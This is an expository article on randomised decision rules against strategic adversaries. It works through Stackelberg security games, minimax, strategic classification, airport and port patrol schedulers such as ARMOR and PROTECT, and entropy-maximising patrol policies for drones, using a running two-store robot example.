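# Decision quality and manipulation resistance in systems that face strategic adversaries

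## Why an adversary who can predict a rule can exploit it

A decision rule maps what a system observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Examples include an airport's schedule of security inspections, a university's admissions cutoff and the route of a patrolling robot. Much of decision theory asks which rule does best in an environment that does not react to it. Problems arise when the environment includes an adversary, meaning any party that learns about the rule and acts to profit from it, whether or not it wishes the system harm. A smuggler who has worked out the inspection schedule is an adversary, and so is an applicant who takes the entrance test a fourth time because the cutoff is public.

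An adversary can study a system that predictably follows a good rule, and then exploit it. A system that acts unpredictably is harder to exploit, but it must sometimes depart from the rule, and so it loses some of the rule's benefit. Game theorists, security researchers and machine learning researchers have all worked on this tradeoff. Much of the difference between their answers comes from different assumptions about what the adversary can see and do.

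### When nobody responds to the rule

In a passive environment, unpredictability is worth nothing. LaValle (2020), in *Randomized Strategies*, gives the standard argument. Let each action $u$ have a known cost $L(u)$, and let a randomised rule choose $u$ with probability $P(u)$. The expected cost of the randomised rule is

$$\sum_u L(u)\,P(u),$$

which is a weighted average of the costs of the single actions. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it. So a rule that always takes the cheapest action does at least as well as any randomised rule, and strictly better than one that gives any weight to a dearer action.

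The result also holds for long sequences of decisions. These can be modeled as a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and moves the world to a new state with known probabilities. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) uses a linear program to find the best rule for such a process, and the rule it finds always picks the same action in a given state.

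In one case, randomizing helps even without an adversary. *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* describes an agent that has no memory and cannot tell which of two states it is in. In one state, action A loses $R$ and changes nothing, while action B wins $R$ and moves the agent to the other state. In the other state, the two actions swap roles. An agent that always chooses the same action soon gets stuck losing $R$ every turn, while one that tosses a coin averages zero. Randomizing helps here only because the agent lacks memory. An agent that remembers its last move can alternate A and B, which is deterministic and wins $R$ every turn after at most one loss.

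### Two stores and one robot

A robot guards two stores, A and B, but can stand in only one of them each night. A thief attacks one store every night. If the robot is there, the attack fails and the owner loses nothing. Otherwise, the owner loses 3 at store A or 1 at store B, and the thief gains the same amount. The thief knows how likely the robot is to be at each store, but not where it will be tonight.

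Guarding A every night protects the valuable store but leaves B unguarded. A party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what it knows of the other's rule. The thief's best response here is to rob B every night, so the owner loses 1 a night.

Suppose the owner instead has the robot toss a fair coin each night to choose between A and B. This makes the robot's location as unpredictable as possible, but the thief doesn't need to predict it. An attack on A succeeds half the time and brings in 1.5 on average, while an attack on B brings in 0.5. The thief therefore attacks A every night, and the owner loses 1.5 a night on average, 50% more than when the robot was predictable.

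A rule that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities is a mixed strategy. The coin is one, and always guarding A is the limiting case in which one action has probability 1. The usual measure of how unpredictable a mixed strategy is comes from information theory. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

Entropy is zero for a certain action and highest for equal odds. With logarithms to base 2, always guarding A has an entropy of 0 and the fair coin has an entropy of 1, the maximum for two actions. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that an observer who wants to identify the outcome of a random choice needs, on average, at least as many probes as the entropy of the distribution. But the formula contains only probabilities, not the values 3 and 1, and the coin fails because it sends the robot to the cheap store as often as to the expensive one.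 Equal odds work in matching pennies, LaValle's example, because every outcome has the same stake. One player wins a peso if two coins match, and the other wins a peso if they differ. A player with a fixed habit loses every round to an opponent who spots it, while a player who flips a fair coin breaks even on average.

Why did the averaging argument fail? It assumed that each action has a fixed cost. Write $p$ for the probability that the robot guards A. If a thief goes to A with some fixed probability $q$, whatever the robot does, the expected loss is

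$$3q(1-p) + (1-q)p .$$

For any given $q$ this is a straight line in $p$, so one of its ends is always among its lowest points, and the owner needs no randomness. A thief who responds to $p$ picks the more profitable store, and the loss becomes

$$\max\{\,3(1-p),\; p\,\}.$$

When one line falls and another rises, the larger of the two can reach its lowest point somewhere in the middle. That happens here, so some mixture of the two stores does better than either the coin or the fixed guard. The next section gives that mixture.

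The two formulas also separate two ways of judging a rule. Decision quality is how well the rule would do if nobody responded to it strategically. If a thief picks a store by tossing his own coin ($q = 1/2$), always guarding A loses 0.5 a night and the robot's coin loses 1, so the fixed guard has the better decision quality. Exploitation loss is what the system loses once adversaries respond to the rule, which is 1 for the fixed guard and 1.5 for the robot's coin. Manipulation resistance means keeping the exploitation loss small. Here the fixed guard is better on both measures, but a rule can easily be best on one and poor on the other.

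All of this assumes that the owner sets the odds before the thief chooses, and sticks to them. Game theorists call this commitment, and a game with this order of moves is called a Stackelberg game. Once the thief has decided to rob B, the owner would prefer to send the robot there that night, but a thief who expects such switches won't base his choice on the announced odds. Commitment is a natural assumption in security work because, as Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2007) observe in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries*, one side can often commit to a mixed strategy that its adversaries watch before choosing their own.

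### What the adversary knows

An adversary may know nothing about the rule, or it may know the probabilities, or it may know the realised draw, meaning the particular action that a randomised rule picks on one occasion. For the two stores, the nightly loss under each assumption is easy to work out. (The thief who knows nothing is again the one who tosses a coin.)

| Robot's rule | Thief knows nothing | Thief knows the probabilities | Thief sees the realised draw |
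|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Always guard B | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

A thief who can see where the robot is standing tonight will always rob the other store. Randomising then averages a loss of 1 with a loss of 3, so the owner should guard A every night, which keeps the loss at 1. A fixed guard is therefore the best rule at both extremes of the thief's knowledge, and a mixture can beat it only in the middle column, where the thief's knowledge lies between them.

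A patrol that works best against an uninformed intruder can fail against one who knows its rule. *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol* (Agmon, Sadov and colleagues, 2008) studies robots that circle a perimeter and either keep going or turn round with some probability. In one example, the perimeter has 12 segments and an intruder needs 11 time steps to get through. Robots that never turn round catch every intruder in 11 of the segments and none in the twelfth, for an average detection rate of 0.9166. Agmon, Sadov and colleagues proved that this patrol is the best one against an intruder who picks a segment blindly, but an intruder who knows the patrol can get through the twelfth segment undetected. Robots that turn at random, with odds chosen to protect the weakest segment, raise detection there from 0 to 0.4287. Their average falls to 0.575 because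 turning takes time and sends them back over segments they have just checked. In *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus report that a well-informed opponent can often get past a deterministic patrol easily, and is sometimes guaranteed to.

Agmon, Sadov and colleagues then had 68 computer science students play the intruder against simulated robots. When the students saw only a still picture, the deterministic patrol caught the most of them, though they knew slightly more than the theory assumed. In one setting 28 per cent picked the last segment, apparently because the picture showed which way the robots were facing. When the students had three minutes to try repeatedly and see the results, they learned fast. In the settings where the patrol never turned, detection dropped from 30 per cent or more to 20 per cent once the researchers left out the first 30 seconds of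 play, and the patrol built for a fully informed intruder now did significantly better than the compromise patrol they compared it with. Agmon, Kraus and colleagues acknowledge in later work that real adversaries mostly have partial knowledge. They may have to estimate the rule from examples of its decisions, a situation that *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models.

*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) compares adversaries that know only an algorithm's odds with adversaries that also see its answers. It studies algorithms that must answer each request before the next one arrives, such as the rule a computer's cache uses to decide what to discard. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but must fix all its requests before the algorithm makes any random choices. Randomness helps greatly against this adversary. For example,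 with a cache of $K$ pages, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than about $K$ times the minimum number of cache misses possible in hindsight, while a randomised one can reduce that factor to the order of $\log K$. An adaptive adversary sees the algorithm's earlier answers before choosing its next request. The strongest version also gets to serve its own requests optimally at the end, and the paper proves that some deterministic algorithm can match any guarantee a randomised one gives against it.

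*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) proves a similar result for teams with secretly hostile members. The worst case can differ for each action the team takes, which amounts to an adversary that moves after the team randomly draws its action. A deterministic policy achieves the best guarantee in this setting, so randomizing can't improve it.

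### Choosing where to strike, and changing what the system sees

An adversary manipulates a rule whenever it uses what it knows or believes about the rule to act at the system's expense. The thief who robs B because the robot is always at A is manipulating the rule in this sense, although he only chooses where to strike and never touches the robot.

Other adversaries change what the system observes. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features, and the Contestant then alters those features at a cost, called the manipulation cost. Strategic classification is now the name for the general problem of classifying people or agents who can alter their features, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*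 (2026) still formulates it the same way.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with scores from 1 to 100. Applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 50, acceptance is worth 1 to them, and each extra point costs a third. If the published cutoff is 50, applicants at 48 and 49 buy the missing points and get in. If it is 52, an applicant at 49 would have to pay 1 for something worth 1, and doesn't. Applicants at 50 and 51 do pay. The rule now makes no mistakes, even though everyone knows it, but these qualified applicants have spent money on points that don't reflect their ability.

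The manipulation cost gives the designer an option that the owner of the two stores lacks. The thief can attack either store equally easily, so the owner can only make both stores poor targets. A Jury can also try to keep the gain from each extra point below the manipulation cost of getting it.

### Five answers

A decision-maker can randomise, choosing the odds that minimise the harm from the adversary's best response. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each side has such odds in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss (Theorem of the Day, *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*). Where the adversary's aims are unknown, Paruchuri and colleagues maximise the entropy of the decisions while keeping the expected reward above a chosen floor. Braverman and Garg raise the probability of acceptance so gradually with the score that manipulating the score is not worthwhile.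 Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, find that keeping people uncertain about which task will earn the higher reward reduces gaming but makes them bear more risk. A hidden rule, which is fixed but not disclosed, relies on the same kind of opacity. Hardt and colleagues keep the rule fixed and public, and take people's responses into account when choosing it.

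## Randomising to leave the adversary no good target

The owner of the two stores can find the best mixture by making both stores equally poor targets. With $p$ again the probability that the robot guards A, an informed thief takes the larger of $3(1-p)$ and $p$, which is lowest where the two are equal:

$$3(1-p) = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

The robot should choose which store to guard at random each night, with odds of three to one in favour of A. The owner then loses 0.75 a night on average, whichever store the thief attacks. The thief could raise this to 1 if the robot always guarded A, or to 1.5 if it tossed a fair coin.

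For stores worth $a$ and $b$, the same calculation gives $p = a/(a+b)$ and a loss of $ab/(a+b)$. If the stores are worth the same, the robot guards each with equal probability. If B held only 0.1, the robot would guard A on about 97 per cent of nights, and anyone could predict its location fairly well. On this view, unpredictability has no value in itself, and the payoffs determine how much of it the owner needs. The three-to-one mixture has an entropy of 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for the coin, yet its exploitation loss is half the coin's.

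Against a thief who picks a store by tossing a coin, the mixture loses 0.75 a night, while the fixed guard loses 0.5. The owner therefore gives up 0.25 in decision quality to cut the exploitation loss by 0.25. The mixture works only while the draw stays secret. A thief who can see where the robot is standing takes 1.5 a night on average.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Could some cleverer rule hold the loss below 0.75? The thief's side of the game shows that none can. Suppose he robs A with probability $q$. He expects $1-q$ on nights when the robot guards A and $3q$ on nights when it guards B, and these are equal at $q = 1/4$, where both come to 0.75. A thief who uses these odds takes 0.75 a night on average whatever the robot does. (He visits the richer store less often because the robot is usually there.)

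So the owner can keep the loss down to 0.75, and the thief can keep it up to 0.75. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the two figures coincide in every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, known as a zero-sum game. If $x$ and $y$ are the two sides' mixed strategies and $L(x,y)$ is the expected loss, then

$$\min_x \max_y L(x,y) \;=\; \max_y \min_x L(x,y).$$

The left side is what the owner can guarantee when he has to reveal his odds first, and the right side is what he can achieve when the thief has to reveal his first. Since the two are equal, publishing the odds doesn't reduce what the owner can guarantee.

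The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't make the mixture the best reply to every thief. The fixed guard is still better against the thief who tosses a coin.

### When the adversary wants something else

A thief's gain may differ from the owner's loss. Suppose the thief can sell the goods from either store for 1, while the owner still loses 3 at A and 1 at B. The thief now expects to gain $1-p$ at A and $p$ at B, so he prefers B when the robot guards A more than half the time.

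If the two sides choose at the same moment, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. Here the robot guards A half the time, the thief robs A a quarter of the time, and the owner loses 0.75 a night. If the owner can commit to a strategy first, he can announce that the robot will guard A with probability 0.51. The thief then robs B every night, and the owner loses only 0.51. By moving closer to even odds, the owner can bring his loss as near to 0.5 as he likes. The fair coin was the worst of the three rules against a thief who shared the owner's valuations, but it is almost exactly right here, because guarding A slightly more than half the time sends this thief to B, where the owner loses less.

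At exactly even odds, the thief has no preference between targets. Game theorists usually assume that he then picks the one that suits the leader, and they call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In *Game Theory for Security*, An and Tambe justify this assumption by noting that the leader can always shift the odds slightly so that the thief strictly prefers that target.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a player who moves first by committing to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each side and neither wants to depart from it. In a zero-sum game, the minimax theorem implies that moving first in this way gives no advantage.

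Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best commitment. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the system takes action $i$, and let $L_{ij}$ and $G_{ij}$ be the system's loss and the adversary's gain when the adversary responds with $j$. For each response $j$ in turn, solve

$$\min_x \sum_i x_i L_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i G_{ij} \ge \sum_i x_i G_{ij'} \;\text{ for every } j',$$

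with the $x_i$ non-negative and adding up to 1. The constraint makes $j$ a best response, so each program finds the cheapest way of inducing one particular attack. The system then adopts the cheapest of these solutions. For the thief who gains 1 at either store there are two programs. The one that induces a robbery at A has its minimum at $p = 1/2$ with a loss of 1.5. The one that induces a robbery at B also has its minimum at $p = 1/2$, with a loss of 0.5, and that is the one to use. All the expressions are linear, so computers solve such programs quickly even when they are large. Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, later showed how to merge them into a single linear program.

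### Several types of adversary

A defender often knows what kinds of adversary exist but not which kind it will face. A Bayesian Stackelberg game gives each type its own payoffs and a probability of appearing. The defender commits to one set of odds over its actions, and each type makes its own best response. Paruchuri and colleagues used such a game for a security robot that patrols a row of houses against robbers who differ in how much they want the goods and how much they fear capture. The robot is more likely to catch a robber at a house that comes early on its route. If the probability of a catch is $\pi$, a catch is worth $c$ and the goods are worth $v$, the robot's expected payoff from an attack on a house along the route is $\pi c - (1-\pi)v$. The game therefore accounts for how effective a patrol is at catching robbers as well as how unpredictable it is.

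The two stores show how a mixture of types affects the odds. Suppose a share $w$ of thieves gain 3 at A and 1 at B, while the rest gain 1 at either. For $p$ between 1/2 and 3/4, the first group robs A and the rest rob B, so the expected loss is

$$3w(1-p) + (1-w)p .$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its lowest point is at one end. When $w$ is above 1/4, the owner should guard A with probability 3/4, and when it is below 1/4, he should use even odds. An owner who knows the share $w$ only roughly may therefore still choose the right odds, unless the true share is close to 1/4.

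Types make the computation much harder. Each combination of responses needs its own linear program, so eight possible responses and four types require $8^4 = 4{,}096$ programs. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. DOBSS, the solver the Los Angeles airport police came to use, replaces the separate programs with a single one in which yes-or-no variables mark each type's response. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues tested both methods on a week of the airport's scheduling problems. DOBSS solved problems with four types within 80 seconds, while the older method could not solve those with more than two types in 20 minutes.

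### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) is the scheduling program built around DOBSS. The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it in August 2007 to decide where and when to place vehicle checkpoints on inbound roads. In November they also began using it to assign dog patrols to terminals. Their earlier practice resembled the fixed guard at store A. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police had staffed one checkpoint a day, kept it in place all day, and chosen its location from a fixed, repeating sequence. The sequence was not based on which roads led to the most important targets.

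In ARMOR's game, the police choose a combination of roads or terminals, and each type of attacker chooses a single road or terminal or decides not to attack. The payoffs depend on the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker, the damage he would do by that route, and his capabilities. Heavy traffic makes a search less effective, so the program uses traffic and passenger volumes by time of day. The game is not zero-sum, because an attacker may gain publicity even if the police catch him. For the dog patrols, the police had up to 784 possible actions and each type of attacker had eight, one for each of seven terminals and one for staying away.

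The solver produces probabilities, and the program then draws a schedule from them. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints to place on three roads, where A and B lead to valuable targets and C doesn't. The program might choose A and B 70 per cent of the time, and each of the other two pairs 15 per cent of the time. Milind Tambe, one of the developers, says in *Police behaving predictably* that "the dice are intelligently loaded". Officers can also force or forbid a checkpoint, for instance because they have specific intelligence. But if they forbid C in this example, the schedule is no longer random, because the program has to choose A and B every time. ARMOR warns users when their overrides depart sharply from the calculated odds. Taylor and colleagues report that, in practice, the police didn't change the schedules.

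The developers first compared ARMOR with a schedule that gives every action equal odds. With one checkpoint and a particular mix of attackers, ARMOR scored −1.72 and the uniform schedule −2.112. The gap was larger for dog units. On one Friday, three units under ARMOR scored 1.37, while six placed uniformly scored −1.47. These scores come from the model, in which attackers have exactly the payoffs that the program assumes. The optimal schedule cannot score lower than the uniform one under those conditions, so only the size of the gap is informative. It suggests that, if the payoffs are about right, choosing the odds well can help more than doubling the number of dogs.

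Evidence from the airport is harder to interpret. Taylor and colleagues list seven stops in January 2009 at which police found firearms, including one vehicle with 16 handguns and several rifles. But nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, or how many the old schedule would have caught. The police also had a larger budget and were running several checkpoints at once, which would have raised the number of finds under any schedule. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that the checkpoint arrests don't come from a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured deterrence either, or whether the new checkpoints made travellers wait longer. Waiting time isn't one of the three factors that determine ARMOR's payoffs, so a schedule could be optimal in the model and still delay travellers.

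### The systems that followed

Other agencies had adopted the same approach by 2012, according to An and Tambe. The US Federal Air Marshals Service had been using IRIS since October 2009 to assign marshals to international flights. The marshals' tours must fit real flight times, and there are so many possible schedules that IRIS needed a faster solver than DOBSS. The Transportation Security Administration was testing GUARDS, which covers hundreds of security activities, at an undisclosed airport.

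The sheriff's department was testing TRUSTS, a scheduler for ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, where passengers can board without passing a barrier. The adversaries are ordinary riders deciding whether to buy a ticket, and one estimate put the annual loss from fare evasion at $5.6 million. TRUSTS maximises ticket sales plus fines. Both are in dollars, so its designers, unlike ARMOR's, didn't have to guess how an attacker values a target, and the department could measure the revenue its patrols recovered.

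PROTECT schedules Coast Guard patrols around ports. The Coast Guard started using it in Boston in April 2011 and in New York in 2012, and The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports that it was extended to Los Angeles and Long Beach. Its evaluation went further than ARMOR's. The developers compared its schedules with human-made ones, and a team of mock attackers analysed the patrols from an adversary's point of view. *PROTECT* reports that the Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success.

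Reports of new deployments have since become rare, and *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that little has been published in recent years on random strategies for physical security. The paper also questions whether announcing the odds is relevant to protecting a venue, since any visitor could become a threat at any time. Commitment helps only against an adversary who has studied the patrols, which such a visitor may never have done.

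### What if the payoffs are wrong?

The main objection to this approach is that it calculates exact odds from guesses. ARMOR's payoffs came from interviews with security experts, and Taylor and colleagues concede that errors in those payoffs can change the optimal schedule arbitrarily. The figures are also hard for outsiders to check. *GUARD* (2025) builds test games from public data because the real values of targets remain largely inaccessible to algorithm developers.

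For the store owner, a 10 per cent error about the thief's gain at one store can triple the loss. Committing to even odds holds the loss to 0.5 if the thief gains exactly 1 at either store. But if he gains 1.1 at A, he expects 0.55 there and 0.5 at B, so he robs A every night and the owner loses 1.5.

ARMOR's developers tested how sensitive their schedules were. Pita and colleagues varied the mix of two attacker types and found that the odds hardly moved while each type's share stayed between 10 and 90 per cent. That is encouraging, and it fits the two-store game, where the odds stay the same over wide ranges of $w$. Taylor and colleagues multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four, and the strategies stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because multiplying the values of both stores by four would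 also leave the robot's odds at three to one. Those odds depend only on the ratio of the two values. If the experts had undervalued only A, and its true value were 6, the right odds would be six to one.

One remedy is to leave a margin for error. If the owner is sure that the thief values A at no more than $r$ times B, he can guard A with probability $r/(1+r)$, and the thief will still have no reason to prefer A. Allowing for $r = 1.5$ raises the probability to 0.6 and the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.6, a small increase compared with the loss of 1.5 that he would otherwise risk. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) cites work that extends this idea to defenders who know only an interval for each payoff, and to attackers whose aversion to risk is unknown. At $r = 3$ the owner is back at the three-to-one mixture, which requires him to know his own losses but nothing about the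 thief. It makes his expected losses equal at the two stores, so he expects to lose 0.75 whatever the thief wants and however badly the thief reasons.

The other part of the objection concerns rationality, since real attackers make mistakes. PROTECT allows for this with a quantal-response model, in which attackers choose better targets more often but not always. In the standard version, the probability of attacking target $j$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda u_j}$, where $u_j$ is the attacker's expected gain and $\lambda$ measures how reliably he picks the best option. At $\lambda = 0$ he chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he approaches a perfect best response. Take the original thief, who gains 3 at A and 1 at B, and set $\lambda = 1$. He will sometimes attack A even when it is the worse target, so the robot should guard it more, with a probability of about 0.88. That reduces the average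 loss to 0.69. But if the thief in fact always picks the better target, he attacks B every night and the average loss is 0.88, so the defender also risks getting the model of the attacker's mistakes wrong.

Experiments with people give some support to ARMOR's schedules. Taylor and colleagues describe a game called "pirates and treasure", in which paid subjects chose which of several guarded stores of gold to attack. The experimenters varied the payoffs and how much the subjects could observe, from nothing to the exact odds. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomisation in every condition, often by a large margin, and newer strategies designed to exploit human errors did better still against some of the players. This is better evidence than the model's own scores, because real people chose the targets. But the subjects were given the payoffs, so the experiments are little evidence of what happens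 when the defender guesses those payoffs wrongly, and terrorists may not behave like volunteers playing for small sums. *Security Applications* (2009) calls laboratory experiments "somewhat unsatisfying" because they leave out features of the real problem, but adds that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible in the field.

All these remedies need at least a rough model of the adversary or a reliable list of the defender's own losses. In *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues use a Stackelberg game when they have a partial model of the adversary and maximise entropy when they have none.

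## Maximising unpredictability above a floor on quality

Some defenders have neither a model of their adversary nor a reliable list of what they could lose. In 2006, Paruchuri and colleagues gave the example of a drone that surveys a region during a humanitarian crisis. Someone who can predict its route might jam its sensors, shoot it down or attack a food convoy while it is elsewhere. The operator doesn't know which of these to expect, or how much harm each would do. Paruchuri and colleagues propose setting a limit on how much reward such a system may lose, then making it as unpredictable as that limit allows.

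This approach assumes a worst-case adversary, one that can tell what situation the system is in and has learned the system's rule through long observation or espionage. Only the outcome of each random draw stays secret, so if the rule were deterministic, the adversary could predict every decision.

### A patrol as a linear program

The drone's patrol is a Markov decision process whose states are the regions it can fly over. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(j \mid s,a)$ the probability that this action moves the drone to state $j$. The standard way to find the best rule is to work with visit counts instead of the rule itself. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the drone takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\alpha_j$ be the probability that it starts in state $j$. The program is

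$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(j,a) - \sum_{s,a} P(j \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) = \alpha_j \;\text{ for every } j,$$

with no $x(s,a)$ below zero. The constraint is bookkeeping: the number of visits to a state must equal the number of starts there plus the number of arrivals from elsewhere. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives the rule, $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a)/x(s)$, where $x(s)$ is the sum of $x(s,a)$ over all actions.

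To measure how unpredictable a rule is, Paruchuri and colleagues take the entropy of the drone's choice in each state and weight it by how often the drone is there:

$$H_W(x) = \sum_s x(s)\,H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

A coin toss in a region that the drone hardly ever visits therefore adds almost nothing. They then make this weighted entropy the thing to maximise, keep the bookkeeping constraints, and add one more:

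$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \ge E_{\min}.$$

The floor $E_{\min}$ is the lowest expected reward the operator will accept. If it equals the highest attainable reward, the program returns the most random of the best rules, which is usually deterministic. Lowering the floor allows rules with higher entropy.

Convex optimisation can solve this problem because the weighted entropy is concave. Each of its terms has the form $-x\log(x/y)$, where $y$ is the total number of visits to the state, and that function is concave in $x$ and $y$ together. Paruchuri and colleagues regard the problem as hard, on the ground that entropy functions of this kind are neither convex nor concave in $x$, so a solver can stop at a local maximum that is not the best solution and may not finish in reasonable time. That objection does apply to a simpler measure they also tried, which adds up the entropies of the states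 without weighting them. Linear programs are still faster to solve than the weighted problem, and the paper's two main methods use only linear programs.

### Mixing the best rule with a uniform one

Both methods pull the best rule towards one that is already very random, normally the uniform rule, which gives every action the same probability. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how strong the pull is.

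CRLP (convex combination for randomisation) takes the visit counts $\bar{x}$ of the uniform rule and requires $x(s,a) \ge \beta\,\bar{x}(s,a)$ everywhere. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that the best solution under this requirement is simply a weighted average,

$$x_\beta = (1-\beta)\,x^* + \beta\,\bar{x},$$

where $x^*$ holds the visit counts of the best rule. The reward then falls in a straight line as $\beta$ rises, so one can read off the $\beta$ that exactly meets the floor. If $E^*$ is the reward of the best rule and $\bar{E}$ that of the uniform one,

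$$\beta = \frac{E^* - E_{\min}}{E^* - \bar{E}} .$$

The two-store example has a single state and two actions. Suppose the owner measures reward as the average loss the robot prevents when a thief chooses a store by tossing a coin. Guarding A then earns 1.5 and guarding B earns 0.5, so the best rule earns 1.5 and the uniform rule earns 1. For a floor at 80 per cent of the best reward, or 1.2, the formula gives $\beta = 0.6$, so the robot guards A with probability $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$.

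With many states, averaging the visit counts can leave the mixture almost deterministic where the drone spends its time. This happens when the best route passes repeatedly through a region that a drone flying at random would seldom reach, because the uniform rule contributes few visits there. BRLP (binary search for randomisation) avoids this by constraining the probability of each action in each state, $\pi(a \mid s) \ge \beta\,\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$, where $\bar{\pi}$ is the uniform rule. The drone's choice in a state must then be at least partly random, however often it visits that state. The solution is no longer a simple average, so the method has to search for $\beta$. It tries one half, solves a linear program, checks the reward against the floor, and keeps halving the interval. In one example with $\beta = 0.4$, the CRLP requirement gave a reward of 26.29 and an entropy of 5.44, while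 the BRLP requirement gave 25.57 and 6.82.

### Drones, teams and probes

Paruchuri and colleagues tested the methods on 10 simulated drone problems, each with 28 to 40 states. A drone could move from each region to four others, and the rewards and transition probabilities were set at random. The highest attainable entropy averaged 8.89, which exceeds the 1 bit of a coin toss because it adds up all the choices made over a flight. Every method except CRLP reached that level once the floor dropped to about half of the maximum reward, so full unpredictability meant giving up roughly half of the reward.

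| Method | Speed | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct maximisation of weighted entropy | Slowest, and slower still as the floor rises | Highest, about 10% above BRLP on average |
| BRLP | About 7 times as fast as direct maximisation | Close to the highest |
| CRLP | About 4 times as fast as BRLP | About 18% below BRLP |

The authors prefer BRLP unless time is very short.

Randomising is harder for teams. In a second set of problems, two drones that cannot communicate look for a landmine, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a convoy's route. Each drone can take a noisy reading or shoot at one side. They destroy the mine only if both shoot at the correct side together. If they shoot at different sides, they damage the road and incur a large penalty, and randomising independently makes this more likely. The paper's algorithm for teams, Rolling Down Randomization, starts from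 the best deterministic plan and lowers the minimum permitted reward in steps. At each step it uses BRLP to randomise one drone's rule while holding the other's fixed, so it chooses each drone's probabilities based on its partner's rule.

Over three time steps, the team reached an entropy of 1.06 while keeping 90 per cent of its best reward, and 3.62 while keeping 50 per cent. Unlike the single drones, the team had not reached maximum entropy at 50 per cent, and the penalty for a mismatch was a large part of the reason. With the floor at 70 per cent and two time steps, cutting that penalty to a twelfth raised the entropy in one problem from 1.87 to 2.53.

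A last experiment tested whether entropy makes the drones harder to predict. It modelled an observer who knows the odds of each action and asks yes-or-no questions about the current one, starting with the likeliest. If four directions have equal odds, the observer needs 2.25 questions on average. If one direction has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the average is 1.5. Over the simulated flights, the number of questions rose steadily with entropy, reaching about nine at an entropy of 8. Observers with slightly wrong odds needed at least as many. The mathematics nearly guarantees this result, since entropy is a lower bound on the average number of such questions. The simulation included no attacks, so it shows that the drones became harder to predict but not that they became safer.

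### An imaginary adversary

Is there a reason to choose entropy over some other measure of spread? Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, found one by a different route. They started with agents that lack the resources to evaluate every option, and whose decisions therefore stay close to some default rule. If the default is uniform, such an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility plus a bonus for entropy:

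$$\max_p \; \sum_i p_i U_i + \tau H(p),$$

where $U_i$ is the utility of action $i$, $\tau$ is the size of the bonus, and the logarithm in $H$ is the natural one. For a single decision this is the problem of the reward floor in another form, because each floor corresponds to some value of $\tau$. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{U_i/\tau}$. That is the formula by which the last section modelled attackers who make mistakes, but here it describes a defender's best rule.

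Ortega and Lee proved that the agent's problem has the same solution as a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent commits to its odds. The adversary sees them and attaches a cost $C_i$ to each action, but must pay for doing so, and the price rises exponentially with the cost it imposes. With $n$ actions, the game is

$$\max_p \min_C \; \sum_i p_i\,(U_i - C_i) + \sum_i \tfrac{1}{n}\, e^{C_i/\tau}.$$

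The adversary does best by making the largest reductions $C_i$ to the value of the actions the agent favours most. If the agent always took the same action, the adversary could concentrate on that one target, so spreading probability across actions limits what the adversary can gain. At the solution, $U_i - C_i$ is the same for every action, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. In the two-store example, a bonus of $\tau \approx 0.91$ leads the robot to guard A with probability 3/4. The imaginary adversary then reduces the value of guarding A by exactly 1 more than that of guarding B, which cancels the difference between 1.5 and 0.5.

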